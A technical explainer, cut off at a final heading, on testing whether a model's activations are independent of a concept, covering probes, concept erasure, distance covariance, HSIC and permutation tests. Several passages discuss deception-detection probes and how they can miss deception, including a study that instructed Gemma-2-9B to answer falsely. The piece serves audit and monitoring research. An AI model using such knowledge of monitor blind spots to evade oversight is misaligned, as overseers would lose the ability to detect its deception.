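# Testing whether a model's activations are independent of a concept: distance covariance, HSIC and their false negatives

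## What it means for activations to be independent of a concept

Distance covariance and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measure how strongly two variables depend on each other. Unlike ordinary correlation, which detects only linear relationships, they can detect relationships of any shape, because with suitable settings their population value is zero only when the two variables are independent. Researchers use them to test whether a model's activations contain information about a property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Often they hope to show that the activations are independent of the property, which takes more work than showing dependence.

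A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). This list is an *activation*, written X, and it often has thousands of coordinates; their number is written p. The *concept*, written C, is a labelled property of the same input, such as gender, race, part of speech, or the truth of a statement. A *probe* is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict C from X without changing the model. A linear probe predicts C from a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant.

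High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept. Low accuracy is ambiguous because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

### Why people want to show that a concept is absent

Much of the demand for independence tests comes from work on fairness. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that language models' representations often encode gender or race, which can bias predictions made from them. A standard test case is a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. The usual remedy is concept erasure, which aims to transform the activations so that no one can recover the concept from them. Anyone who uses it then needs to check whether it worked. Simai and colleagues warn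 that erasure does not guarantee fairness, and that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection.

Privacy raises the same problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share an image model's activations instead of chest X-rays. The recipients may use the activations to detect a collapsed lung, but they should not be able to learn which patients have a chest tube, since that reveals past invasive treatment.

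In monitoring, an operator who trains a probe to detect deception wants to treat a negative result as evidence that the model is not being deceptive. That is reasonable only if deception would have changed the activations in a way the probe can detect.

### Four claims that people confuse

Someone who reports that "the concept is not in the activations" may mean any of the following:

- **Uncorrelated.** Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with C.
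- **Linearly unreadable.** No linear probe predicts C better than a constant guess does.
- **Independent.** The joint distribution of X and C equals the product of their separate distributions. For a concept with two values, this means that the activations have the same distribution in both groups.
- **Unused.** Removing or altering the information about C in X would leave the model's output as it is.

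Zero correlation and linear unreadability are nearly equivalent. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear concept erasure, proves that they are equivalent for categorical concepts under a convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. The proof uses the mean activation of each category. The covariance between a coordinate Xⱼ and the indicator of category c equals P(C = c) × (E[Xⱼ | C = c] − E[Xⱼ]), so it is zero exactly when the category's mean equals the overall mean. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss within a category is at least its loss at the category's mean activation. So if all categories share one mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if no linear predictor does better than a constant on cross-entropy, the categories must share one mean.

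The condition on the loss matters in practice because many audits report something else, commonly AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. He and colleagues observe that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the group means are equal. For example, a coordinate might always be 0 in the negative group, while in the positive group it equals 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression with unlimited data returns a constant, yet the raw coordinate ranks a positive case above a negative one 90% of the time. He and colleagues also warn that if a logistic probe is trained and tested on the data used to fit a linear eraser, its AUROC gives no information about new data. The eraser equalises the group means on the data it is fitted to, so a probe trained to its optimum on that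 same data must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation or linear unreadability, because it rules out prediction by any function of X. Activations can meet both weaker conditions without being independent of the concept, since two groups with the same mean can still differ in spread, in shape, or in how their coordinates vary together. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives one way to look for such differences in a language model. It compares the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate activation, with a small neural network that first corrects the activation. The difference in accuracy is called the "probe gap", and a large gap indicates that the layer encodes the information nonlinearly.

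There are intermediate claims between linear unreadability and independence, one for each family of probes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines guardedness as the inability of a specific family of classifiers to predict the concept. A concept guarded against one family may not be guarded against a larger one. Guardedness can also fail when one classifier's outputs are fed into another. *LEACE* notes that the class probabilities of a multiclass logistic regression can leak an erased concept to a second classifier.

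Even when the activations X and the concept C are dependent, a particular probe may fail to predict C from X, and so may every practical probe. *LEACE* gives the extreme case, in which the activations encode the concept cryptographically. X would then determine C, but under standard assumptions about computational hardness, decoding C would be infeasible, so every probe that could be trained in practice would score at chance.

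Whether X and C are independent also depends on the population. Suppose that X equals C in one half of a dataset and the opposite of C in the other half, with both values of C equally common in each. X and C are then independent over the whole dataset, even though X determines C within each half. He et al. use the term "conditional leakage" for dependence among cases that share a task label. In their hospital setting, the relevant comparison is among patients with the same diagnosis, because diagnosis is itself correlated with having a chest tube.

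### Dependence and use

The joint distribution of X and C gives only a partial answer to whether the model uses a concept, because use is a matter of cause and effect. If X contains everything the rest of the computation receives, then the output is a function of X, so it is independent of C whenever X is. *LEACE* relies on this reasoning when it treats shared information between the concept and the hidden states as a necessary condition for use. One token's activation rarely contains everything the rest of the computation receives, because later layers also use the activations of other tokens. Two activations can each be independent of C even when the pair determines it.

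It is more often wrong to infer that a model uses a concept because its activations depend on it. A model may compute something early on and never use it again, or carry a property of the input that its task does not require. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) pointed to evidence that probes find linguistic properties the model's training task did not need, and proposed checking for use more directly, by removing the property from the activations and measuring how the model's performance changes. *LEACE* repeated that experiment for parts of speech in the language model BERT and found that removal hurt performance most at layer 11, although linear probes for part of speech work best at earlier layers.

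In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made a finer comparison in a setting close to deception monitoring. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions wrongly, took a probe for truth in the model, and used a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active components out of thousands) to break the activations into features. They ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's True/False answer. The top 200 of each ranking shared only 22 features. Deleting the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while deleting equally large sets that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and measured the flips on the other, the difference shrank to 12.2% against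 8.5%. The direction of the result held, but its size in this one model and task is less certain than the first figures suggest.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object tokens very well, but replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little. Probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether a model relies on a concept. Distance covariance and HSIC also measure only whether activations are independent of a concept, so testing whether the model uses it requires experiments that intervene on the model.

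### A running example

A small artificial example shows how these claims differ. Let the p coordinates of X be independent standard normal variables, and let the concept C be the sign of X₁X₂, so that C is +1 when the first two coordinates have the same sign and −1 when they have opposite signs. The remaining p − 2 coordinates are noise.

Suppose that X₁ equals 1.3. Then C is +1 if X₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the two values of C are equally likely. They are also equally likely for any other value of X₁ and, by symmetry, for any value of X₂. No single coordinate carries information about the concept, but X₁ and X₂ together determine it.

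| Claim | True in the example? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| X and C are uncorrelated | Yes | E[XⱼC] = 0 for every coordinate |
| No linear probe reads C | Yes, under any convex loss | Both groups have mean zero |
| X and C are independent | No | X₁X₂ gives C exactly |
| The model does not use C | Undetermined | It depends on what later layers compute |

The qualification about convex losses matters even in this example. A rule that predicts +1 when X₁ + X₂ exceeds about 0.95, and −1 otherwise, is right 62.5% of the time. Logistic regression does not find this rule because the rule does not lower the loss that logistic regression minimises.

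In *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*, Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013) tested their method on data of this kind, in which the product of two normal coordinates sets the sign of a third variable. They compare this to coffee, which becomes sweeter only if you both add sugar and stir.

Concepts in an ordinary language model are probably rarely hidden this well. *LEACE* cites interpretability work that describes networks as encoding features in linear subspaces, and a concept encoded that way usually shifts the group means, so a linear probe can find it. The example matters more when someone has removed the linear trace or trained a model with a penalty on it. *LEACE* leaves open whether training under such a constraint would lead a network to encode a protected attribute entirely nonlinearly.

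### What a hypothesis test reports

An auditor has only a sample of n activations with their labels, not the whole population. Even when X and C are independent, the two groups in a sample differ slightly by chance. A hypothesis test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would easily produce.

The *null hypothesis* is that X and C are independent. The auditor computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow with dependence, such as distance covariance or HSIC. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the *p-value* as the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. The auditor fixes a cut-off, the *level*, in advance, usually at 0.05, and rejects independence when the p-value is at or below it. If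 X and C are independent, a valid test at level 0.05 wrongly rejects independence in at most 5% of samples.

*Power* is the probability that the test rejects when a specified dependence is present. A *false negative* is a failure to reject in that case, and its probability is one minus the power. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that a test with 80% power misses the effect 20% of the time, and that a null result becomes more ambiguous as power falls.

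How strongly a non-rejection supports independence depends on the test's power. At level 0.05, a test fails to reject 95% of the time under independence. If its power against some dependence is 10%, it fails to reject 90% of the time when that dependence is present. Non-rejection alone is then only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as probable under independence as under that dependence, which is almost no evidence for independence. At 80% power the ratio is 4.75. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) cites a convention that treats a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence for a null hypothesis and 32 as strong. At level 0.05, non-rejection alone reaches those ratios at about 88% and 97% power.

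Researchers regularly skip this step. According to Halsey, around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. Pawel and colleagues looked at 15 effects that a large replication project in cancer biology had treated as null results. The project counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original study nor the repeat reached significance. Pawel and colleagues found that both studies could exclude effects beyond a generous margin for only 4 of the 15.

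Statisticians disagree about how far knowing a test's power solves this problem. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* explains that, in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, a researcher may act as though the null hypothesis were true after a non-rejection if they know roughly how often that decision is wrong. Greenland and colleagues object that 90% power does not mean a 10% chance of error in the case at hand. Power is a long-run rejection rate under one particular alternative, and data with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 can fit that alternative better than the null. This objection is sound, and it is a reason to report the observed statistic as well as the verdict. An auditor still needs to know the power, because without it they cannot tell whether a non-rejection reflects independence or a test too weak to detect the concept.

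Testing for independence has a difficulty that comparing two averages does not, because dependence can take infinitely many forms and each power figure applies to only one of them. A test that compares group means can have 99% power against a shift in those means and still reject in the running example hardly more often than its 5% false-alarm rate, however large the sample.

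## Computing distance covariance and HSIC

Distance covariance and HSIC both compare the joint distribution of X and C with the product of their separate distributions, using only distances or similarities between pairs of samples. Distance covariance came from statistics and HSIC from machine learning, but researchers later showed that they are the same measure with different choices of distance or kernel.

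### From characteristic functions to distances

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced distance covariance in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*. They started from the characteristic function, which describes a distribution by the average value of waves of every frequency. For the activations it is f_X(t) = E[exp(i⟨t, X⟩)], where t is a vector of p frequencies. If C is a single number, the joint characteristic function is f_XC(t, s) = E[exp(i⟨t, X⟩ + isC)]. X and C are independent exactly when f_XC(t, s) = f_X(t) f_C(s) for every t and s. Distance covariance is the square root of a weighted total of the squared gaps:

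dCov²(X, C) = ∫∫ |f_XC(t, s) − f_X(t) f_C(s)|² w(t, s) dt ds

The weight is w(t, s) = 1 / (c_p c₁ |t|^(1+p) |s|²), where c_p and c₁ are constants that depend only on the number of coordinates. At each pair of frequencies, the gap is the covariance between a wave in X and a wave in C. The weight is positive everywhere, so the integral is zero only if every gap is zero.

Many other positive weights would also give zero only under independence. Székely and colleagues chose one whose integral is infinite. If the integral were finite, shrinking both variables by a common factor would push the rescaled statistic towards the ordinary squared correlation. A strong dependence with zero correlation could then score almost zero just because of the units used.

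Nobody needs to evaluate the integral, because this weight converts waves into distances. Integrating (1 − cos⟨t, x⟩) / (c_p |t|^(1+p)) over all t gives exactly |x|, the Euclidean length of x. Applying this to both variables yields the expectation form:

dCov²(X, C) = E[|X − X′| |C − C′|] + E|X − X′| E|C − C′| − 2E[|X − X′| |C − C″|]

Here (X′, C′) and (X″, C″) are further independent draws from the same population. Both distances in the first term come from the same pair of inputs, while the two distances in the last term share only one input.

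The ordinary covariance between |X − X′| and |C − C′| is simpler, but it can be zero or negative when X and C are dependent. This happens, for example, when the activations for a rare concept sit in the middle of a much wider cloud, because pairs with different labels are then closer together than the average pair. The last term in the formula corrects for some inputs being far from everything and others being close to everything.

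For a sample of n activations with their labels, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the n × n matrix of distances between activations, a_kl = |X_k − X_l|, and the matrix of distances between labels, b_kl = |C_k − C_l|.
2. Double-centre each matrix by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from every entry and adding back the overall mean. This gives A and B, whose rows and columns all sum to zero.
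3. Multiply matching entries and average over all n² of them: dCov²ₙ = (1/n²) Σ A_kl B_kl.

Distance correlation rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

dCor²(X, C) = dCov²(X, C) / √(dCov²(X, X) dCov²(C, C))

For two normal variables with ordinary correlation ρ, Székely and colleagues show that dCor lies between about 0.89|ρ| and |ρ|. Shifting or rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves dCor unchanged. Stretching individual coordinates changes it, because coordinates with large variance dominate the distances.

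Published values of distance covariance follow different conventions. Székely and colleagues use "distance covariance" for the square root, while Lyons (2011), in *Distance covariance in metric spaces*, uses "dcov" for the squared quantity.

### A three-point example

Let a one-dimensional activation x take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the concept be y = x², which takes the corresponding values 1, 0 and 1. The product xy then takes the values −1, 0 and 1, so x and xy both have mean zero and the covariance of x and y is 0.

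The row means of the distance matrix for x are 1, 2/3 and 1, and the overall mean is 8/9. For y the row means are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the overall mean is 4/9. The entry for x = −1 and x = 1, for instance, becomes 2 − 1 − 1 + 8/9 = 8/9, and the matching entry for y becomes 0 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 4/9 = −2/9. The nine entries fall into four groups:

| Values of x compared | Entries | Distance in x | Distance in y | A | B | A × B |
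|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 with itself | 2 | 0 | 0 | −10/9 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 0 with itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4/9 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| 0 with −1 or 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| −1 with 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8/9 | −2/9 | −16/81 |

The products sum to (40 + 32 + 32 − 32)/81 = 72/81, and dividing by nine gives dCov² = 8/81, or about 0.099. The same steps give 40/81 for x with itself and 16/81 for y with itself. So dCor² = 8/√(40 × 16) = 1/√10, or about 0.316, and dCor is about 0.562. Distance covariance therefore detects the dependence, while ordinary covariance does not.

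### Why the estimate is positive even under independence

The value 8/81 is exact because the three points make up the whole population. If they were instead a random sample of three, 8/81 would be no evidence of dependence. The sample statistic dCov²ₙ equals the weighted integral of squared gaps between the sample's characteristic functions, so it cannot be negative, and chance produces some gaps in every sample. A step in the proof by Székely and colleagues implies that its mean under independence is

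((n − 1)/n²) × E|X − X′| × E|C − C′|

For n = 3 and the distributions in the example, this is (2/9) × (8/9) × (4/9), or about 0.088, and the observed value of 0.099 is only slightly higher.

Most of this bias comes from comparing each sample with itself. These distances are the zeros on the diagonals of the distance matrices. Double-centring makes them negative in both A and B, so their products are positive whether or not X and C are related. Under independence, the diagonal contributes a fraction (n − 1)/n of the statistic's expected value.

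The bias can be severe for activations. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an activation has many coordinates that depend only weakly on one another, the distances between samples become nearly equal. In the extreme case where all n activations are the same distance apart, the distances carry no information about any label, but the formula above still gives dCor²ₙ = 1/√(n − 1) for every two-valued concept, regardless of which samples have which label. With 100 samples, dCor² is about 0.10 and dCor about 0.32, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate dependence.

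Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, remove the bias with a different centring, *U-centring*. It sets the diagonal to zero and changes the divisors elsewhere. For k ≠ l,

Ã_kl = a_kl − (sum of row k)/(n − 2) − (sum of column l)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

The estimate is then the sum of Ã_kl B̃_kl over all k ≠ l, divided by n(n − 3). It requires at least four samples. Székely and Rizzo prove that its expected value equals the population dCov². They also show that adding a constant to all the off-diagonal distances leaves the U-centred matrix unchanged, and that the matrix is zero when all samples are equally far apart. The corrected estimate is therefore 0 in the extreme case just described.

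Under independence, the corrected estimate averages zero, so it is often slightly negative. U-centring removes the bias but not the random variation, so an auditor still needs a threshold, usually set by shuffling the labels.

### HSIC and the choice of kernel

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, and Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues (2007) built a hypothesis test on it in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*. HSIC uses a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function that measures the similarity of two activations as the inner product of their feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′). These vectors may have infinitely many entries, but computing HSIC requires only the kernel's values. A second kernel l(c, c′), with feature vectors ψ(c) and ψ(c′), measures the similarity of two concept values.

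The construction extends the ordinary covariance matrix. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, begin with the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of two variables and take the sum of its squared entries as a measure of linear dependence. HSIC replaces the coordinates with kernel features. The result is the *cross-covariance operator*, in effect a possibly infinite matrix of covariances between features of X and features of C:

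Σ = E[(φ(X) − μ_X) ⊗ (ψ(C) − μ_C)]

Here μ_X and μ_C are the mean feature vectors, and ⊗ multiplies every feature of X by every feature of C. HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of Σ, which equals the sum of the squared entries of Σ and also the sum of its squared singular values.

The largest singular value is the greatest possible covariance between f(X) and g(C) when the functions f and g are each a combination of kernel features and have norm at most one. In this sense HSIC measures how well a family of nonlinear probes could do. The limit on the norm keeps the functions smooth. Without it, as Akbari and colleagues explain, very complex functions could show a covariance in a finite sample even when the variables are independent. For example, a function with a sharp spike at each sampled activation could reproduce any set of labels.

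To estimate HSIC, fill an n × n matrix K with the values k(X_k, X_l) and a matrix L with the values l(C_k, C_l), and compute

HSICₙ = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the mean. This is the distance covariance algorithm with similarities in place of distances: HKH is the double-centred K, and the trace sums the products of matching entries. The estimate has the same kind of upward bias. For kernels that give every point a similarity of 1 with itself, Gretton and colleagues find a mean under independence of about (1/n)(1 − ‖μ_X‖²)(1 − ‖μ_C‖²). They also give an unbiased estimator that never uses the same sample twice in one term. U-centring K and L, after setting their diagonals to zero, gives the same result.

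The kernels determine which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. The features of the linear kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ are the coordinates themselves, so if both kernels are linear, HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between the coordinates of X and C. This sum is zero in the three-point example, when C is the sign of X₁X₂, and whenever an eraser has removed all covariance between the activations and the concept. Computing HSIC with linear kernels after linear erasure therefore only confirms that the eraser removed the covariance.

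Adding features lets HSIC detect more kinds of dependence, though any finite list of polynomial features misses some. In the three-point example, the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′² has the features x and x². Their covariances with y are 0 and 2/9, so HSIC with a linear kernel on y is 4/81. Similarly, including products of two coordinates detects the dependence when the concept is the sign of X₁X₂. These products are not enough when the concept is the sign of X₁X₂X₃, because the two groups then have the same means, variances and covariances.

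A *characteristic* kernel avoids this gap because it never gives two different distributions the same mean feature vector. If both kernels are characteristic, the population HSIC is zero only when X and C are independent. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)) with bandwidth σ, is characteristic for activations. For a concept with a fixed set of categories, the delta kernel, which equals 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise, is enough. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a paper on making language models unlearn text, uses a Gaussian kernel on the model's representations and a delta kernel on tokens.

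The guarantee concerns only whether the population value is zero. Simai and colleagues, who train their eraser with an HSIC penalty, point out that HSIC and mutual information are both lowest under independence but are not necessarily highest under the same conditions. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the activations, whereas HSIC changes with their geometry and with the bandwidth. An HSIC of 0.001 in one layer and 0.002 in another therefore does not show that the second layer contains more information about the concept.

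### Why the two statistics are equivalent

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that distance covariance is a special case of HSIC. Every kernel defines a squared distance between feature vectors:

ρ(x, x′) = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

Conversely, a suitable distance defines a kernel, once someone picks a reference point x₀:

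k(x, x′) = ½[ρ(x, x₀) + ρ(x′, x₀) − ρ(x, x′)]

If the kernels and distances match in this way for both variables, then dCov² = 4 × HSIC. To prove this, we write each distance in terms of its kernel and multiply the distance for X by the distance for C. Any term that leaves out one of the four arguments cancels because the joint and product distributions have the same marginal distributions, so only (−2k)(−2l) = 4kl remains.

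The three-point example confirms the factor of four. With 0 as the reference point, the kernel for x has two features on these points, the indicators of x = −1 and x = 1. The kernel for y has the single feature y. Each feature of x has covariance 1/3 − (1/3)(2/3) = 1/9 with y, so HSIC is 2 × (1/9)² = 2/81, and four times that is 8/81.

The result also shows that the standard versions use different distances. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to the distance 2 − 2exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)), which levels off near 2 once two points are several bandwidths apart, whereas Euclidean distance keeps growing. Running both versions on the same activations therefore means testing with two distances. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other distances in the family can give more powerful tests than the usual Euclidean distance.

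Lyons extended distance covariance to general metric spaces and showed that zero distance covariance implies independence exactly when the spaces have *strong negative type*. In a space of negative type, twice the average distance between points drawn from two different distributions is at least the sum of the average distances between points drawn from the same distribution. Strong negative type also requires that the two sides be equal only if the distributions are identical. Euclidean space has this property. Lyons also argued that the sample distance covariance converges to the population value in any metric space. *Asymptotic Behaviour of the Empirical Distance Covariance for Dependent Data* (2020) reports a later correction, which confirms the result for spaces of negative type but leaves the general case open.

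Two popular alternatives to Euclidean distance lack the property:

- **City-block distance** adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. The squared distance covariance then becomes the sum of its values for the separate coordinates. When C is the sign of X₁X₂, no single coordinate carries information about C, so the total is exactly zero.
- **Cosine distance** (one minus the cosine of the angle between two activations) is half the squared Euclidean distance between the activations after rescaling each to length one. Squared Euclidean distance corresponds to a linear kernel. With a two-valued concept, the statistic therefore detects only a difference between the groups' mean directions.

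Lyons fixes distances of this kind by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square root of either one restores the guarantee, but with cosine distance the guarantee covers only the activations' directions, not their lengths.

### What the statistics measure when the concept has two values

Most audits concern a concept that is either present or absent. Let C be 1 or 0, let π be the probability that C = 1, and let P and Q be the distributions of the activations in the two groups. Since independence means P = Q, the test compares two clouds of activations. On the inputs with C = 1, the joint distribution differs from the product distribution by π(1 − π)(P − Q), and on the inputs with C = 0 by the same amount with the opposite sign. Putting this into the definition of distance covariance gives

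dCov²(X, C) = 2π²(1 − π)² × D(P, Q)

where D is the *energy distance* between the groups:

D(P, Q) = 2E|Z − W| − E|Z − Z′| − E|W − W′|

Here Z and Z′ are independent draws from P, and W and W′ are independent draws from Q. In the three-point example, the group with y = 1 contains −1 and 1, and the other contains only 0. The average distance is 1 between the groups, 1 within the first group and 0 within the second, so D = 2 × 1 − 1 − 0 = 1. With π = 2/3, the formula again gives 2 × (4/9) × (1/9) × 1 = 8/81. The groups have the same mean, and the energy distance comes entirely from the difference in spread.

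HSIC reduces in the same way to the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which is the distance between the groups' mean feature vectors. With a delta kernel on the concept, HSIC = 2π²(1 − π)² × MMD². The MMD is also the largest difference between the groups' average scores that any probe can produce, if a probe is a function of norm at most one. Sejdinovic and colleagues prove that the energy distance is twice the squared MMD for the matching kernel. With more than two categories and a delta kernel, HSIC is the sum over categories of P(C = c)² times the squared MMD between that category's activations and those of the whole population.

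The factor π²(1 − π)² makes dCov² small when the concept is rare. Suppose a model is deceptive in 1% of a monitoring dataset. For the same two clouds, dCov² is about 640 times smaller than in a balanced dataset, while the bias under independence is only about 25 times smaller. The ratio of dCov² to that bias is proportional to nπ(1 − π), so the 1% dataset needs roughly 25 times as many samples to reach the same ratio. Collecting more deceptive examples is usually a better use of effort than adding honest ones. It changes π and therefore dCov², but independence still means P = Q as long as the new examples come from the same group distributions.

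### Computational cost

Both statistics compare every pair of the n samples, and each comparison uses all p coordinates, so computing time grows as n²p and memory for the matrices grows as n². For 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates, the distances take about 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, and each matrix occupies 0.8 gigabytes in double precision. At 100,000 activations, each matrix occupies 80 gigabytes.

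Multiplying out KHLH takes time proportional to n³. Once K and L are available, centring them and summing the products of matching entries instead takes time proportional to only n². The formulas need only the row sums, the overall sums and the sum of products, so an auditor can accumulate these block by block without storing the matrices. The number of coordinates affects only the time taken to compute the pairwise activation distances, which a permutation test can reuse for every shuffle of the labels.

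With *random features*, the computation grows linearly with n instead of quadratically. The Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos⟨w, x − x′⟩ over random frequency vectors w, whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. The method draws m such vectors and computes cos⟨w, X⟩ and sin⟨w, X⟩ for each, giving 2m features per activation. After these features are divided by √m, HSIC is approximately the sum of their squared covariances with the concept's features. For a two-valued concept, this amounts to comparing the two groups' means on each of the 2m features. The time grows as npm and the memory as nm, while the typical error in each kernel value shrinks as 1/√m. With 100,000 activations and m = 1,000, the work falls by a factor of 100 and the features fit in 1.6 gigabytes.

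The random features are functions of X, so they are independent of C whenever X is, and the approximation cannot create dependence in the population. It can still miss dependence, because a finite set of waves does not distinguish every pair of distributions. If the activations are bounded, a randomly drawn wave will have different means under two given unequal distributions with probability one, but the difference may be too small to detect with the available samples.

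Random projections can approximate distance covariance. The sampling method above does not apply directly because the weight in distance covariance has an infinite integral, so it cannot serve as a probability distribution for the frequencies. A vector's length is proportional to the average absolute value of its projection onto a random direction, so dCov²(X, C) is proportional to the average of dCov²(⟨u, X⟩, C) over random directions u. Each projection reduces an activation to a single number, and sorting-based algorithms compute distance covariance between single numbers in time proportional to n log n.

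## Getting a valid p-value from activation data

To use distance covariance or HSIC as a test, an auditor needs to know how large a value could arise by chance. Standard approximations are risky for activations. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) simulated a related statistic with 100 samples per group, and the shape of its null distribution changed greatly as the number of categories rose from 5 to 10,000. A common shortcut for HSIC is to fit a gamma distribution, but *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) notes that this approximation is not consistent at every significance level. A permutation test avoids such approximations by shuffling the labels.

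### The permutation test

1. Compute the statistic from the activations and their true labels. Call it T₀.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, leave the activations in place, and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat the second step M times to obtain T₁, …, T_M.
4. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as T₀) / (M + 1).
5. Reject independence if p is at or below the chosen level.

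This controls false alarms if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If they are also independent of the activations, then every order of the labels is equally likely given the activations and the unordered list of labels. The true order is therefore a uniform random draw, and each shuffle is another independent draw. This makes T₀, T₁, …, T_M independent draws from one distribution, so without ties T₀ is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 values. The p-value is at most k/(M + 1) only when T₀ is among the k largest, which happens with probability k/(M + 1). Ties can only make such a small p-value less likely.

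With 999 shuffles and no ties, the test rejects true independence in exactly 5% of samples at level 0.05. With 500 shuffles, it rejects in 25/501, or 4.99%. The argument holds for any statistic, sample size and number of coordinates. The upward bias of the uncorrected statistics does not invalidate the test, because it raises T₀ and the shuffled values alike.

### Why the true order counts as one of the shuffles

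The added 1 in the formula represents the unshuffled data. Many programs leave it out and report b/M, where b is the number of shuffled values at least as large as T₀. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this raises the false-alarm rate at level α to (⌊Mα⌋ + 1)/(M + 1), where ⌊Mα⌋ is Mα rounded down. With 500 shuffles, the rate is 5.2% at level 0.05, which hardly matters, but 0.2% at level 0.001, which is twice what it should be.

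The error becomes serious with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will have a b/M of zero, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. An audit of 32 layers at 100 token positions has 3,200 tests, and with 500 shuffles per test it would produce about six such zeros by chance.

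With M shuffles plus the true order, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1). Simai and colleagues used 500 shuffles to test the output of their eraser, so none of their p-values could be below 1/501, or about 0.002. That is small enough for a single test at level 0.05, but it would be too large for testing 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests and gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Such an audit would need at least 639 shuffles to reject independence at any layer, even if every layer encoded the concept perfectly.

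### Tokens, templates and authors

The proof requires every order of the labels to be equally likely given the activations. Activation datasets often violate this assumption because they contain groups of related samples.

Suppose a researcher labels each of 200 prompts by tossing a coin and gives that label to all 50 of the prompt's tokens. The labels are then independent of the activations. But tokens from the same prompt share a topic and style, so their activations are similar. If a fifth of the variance in each coordinate lies between prompts, the difference in mean activation between the two labels has 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times the variance it would have with 10,000 unrelated tokens. Shuffling the labels token by token splits each prompt between the two groups, so the shuffled differences have only the smaller variance. A test that compares the group means of one coordinate at level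 0.05 would then give a false alarm in about 55% of such datasets. With ten independent coordinates like this, HSIC with linear kernels would give one in more than 99%.

Ordinary shuffling would be valid if the researcher had instead chosen each token's label by a separate coin toss, however similar the tokens were. The problem arises when both the activations and the labels are grouped.

Templates and authors create the same kind of grouping. A set of 1,000 prompts that paraphrase 20 templates provides only 20 independent samples if each template always has the same label. When the concept is the author's gender and each author contributes many texts, the men in the sample will differ in style from the women by chance, and a sensitive test will detect this. Shuffling single texts counts each author's habits many times as evidence about gender.

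Grouping can also hide a dependence. Suppose every template appears once with each of the concept's two values, and 90% of the variance in a coordinate lies between templates. The differences between templates cancel when the researcher compares the two values, but ordinary shuffling puts them back into the null distribution. For a comparison of means, this makes the threshold about three times too high, so the test misses dependence that it should find.

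### Shuffling whole prompts

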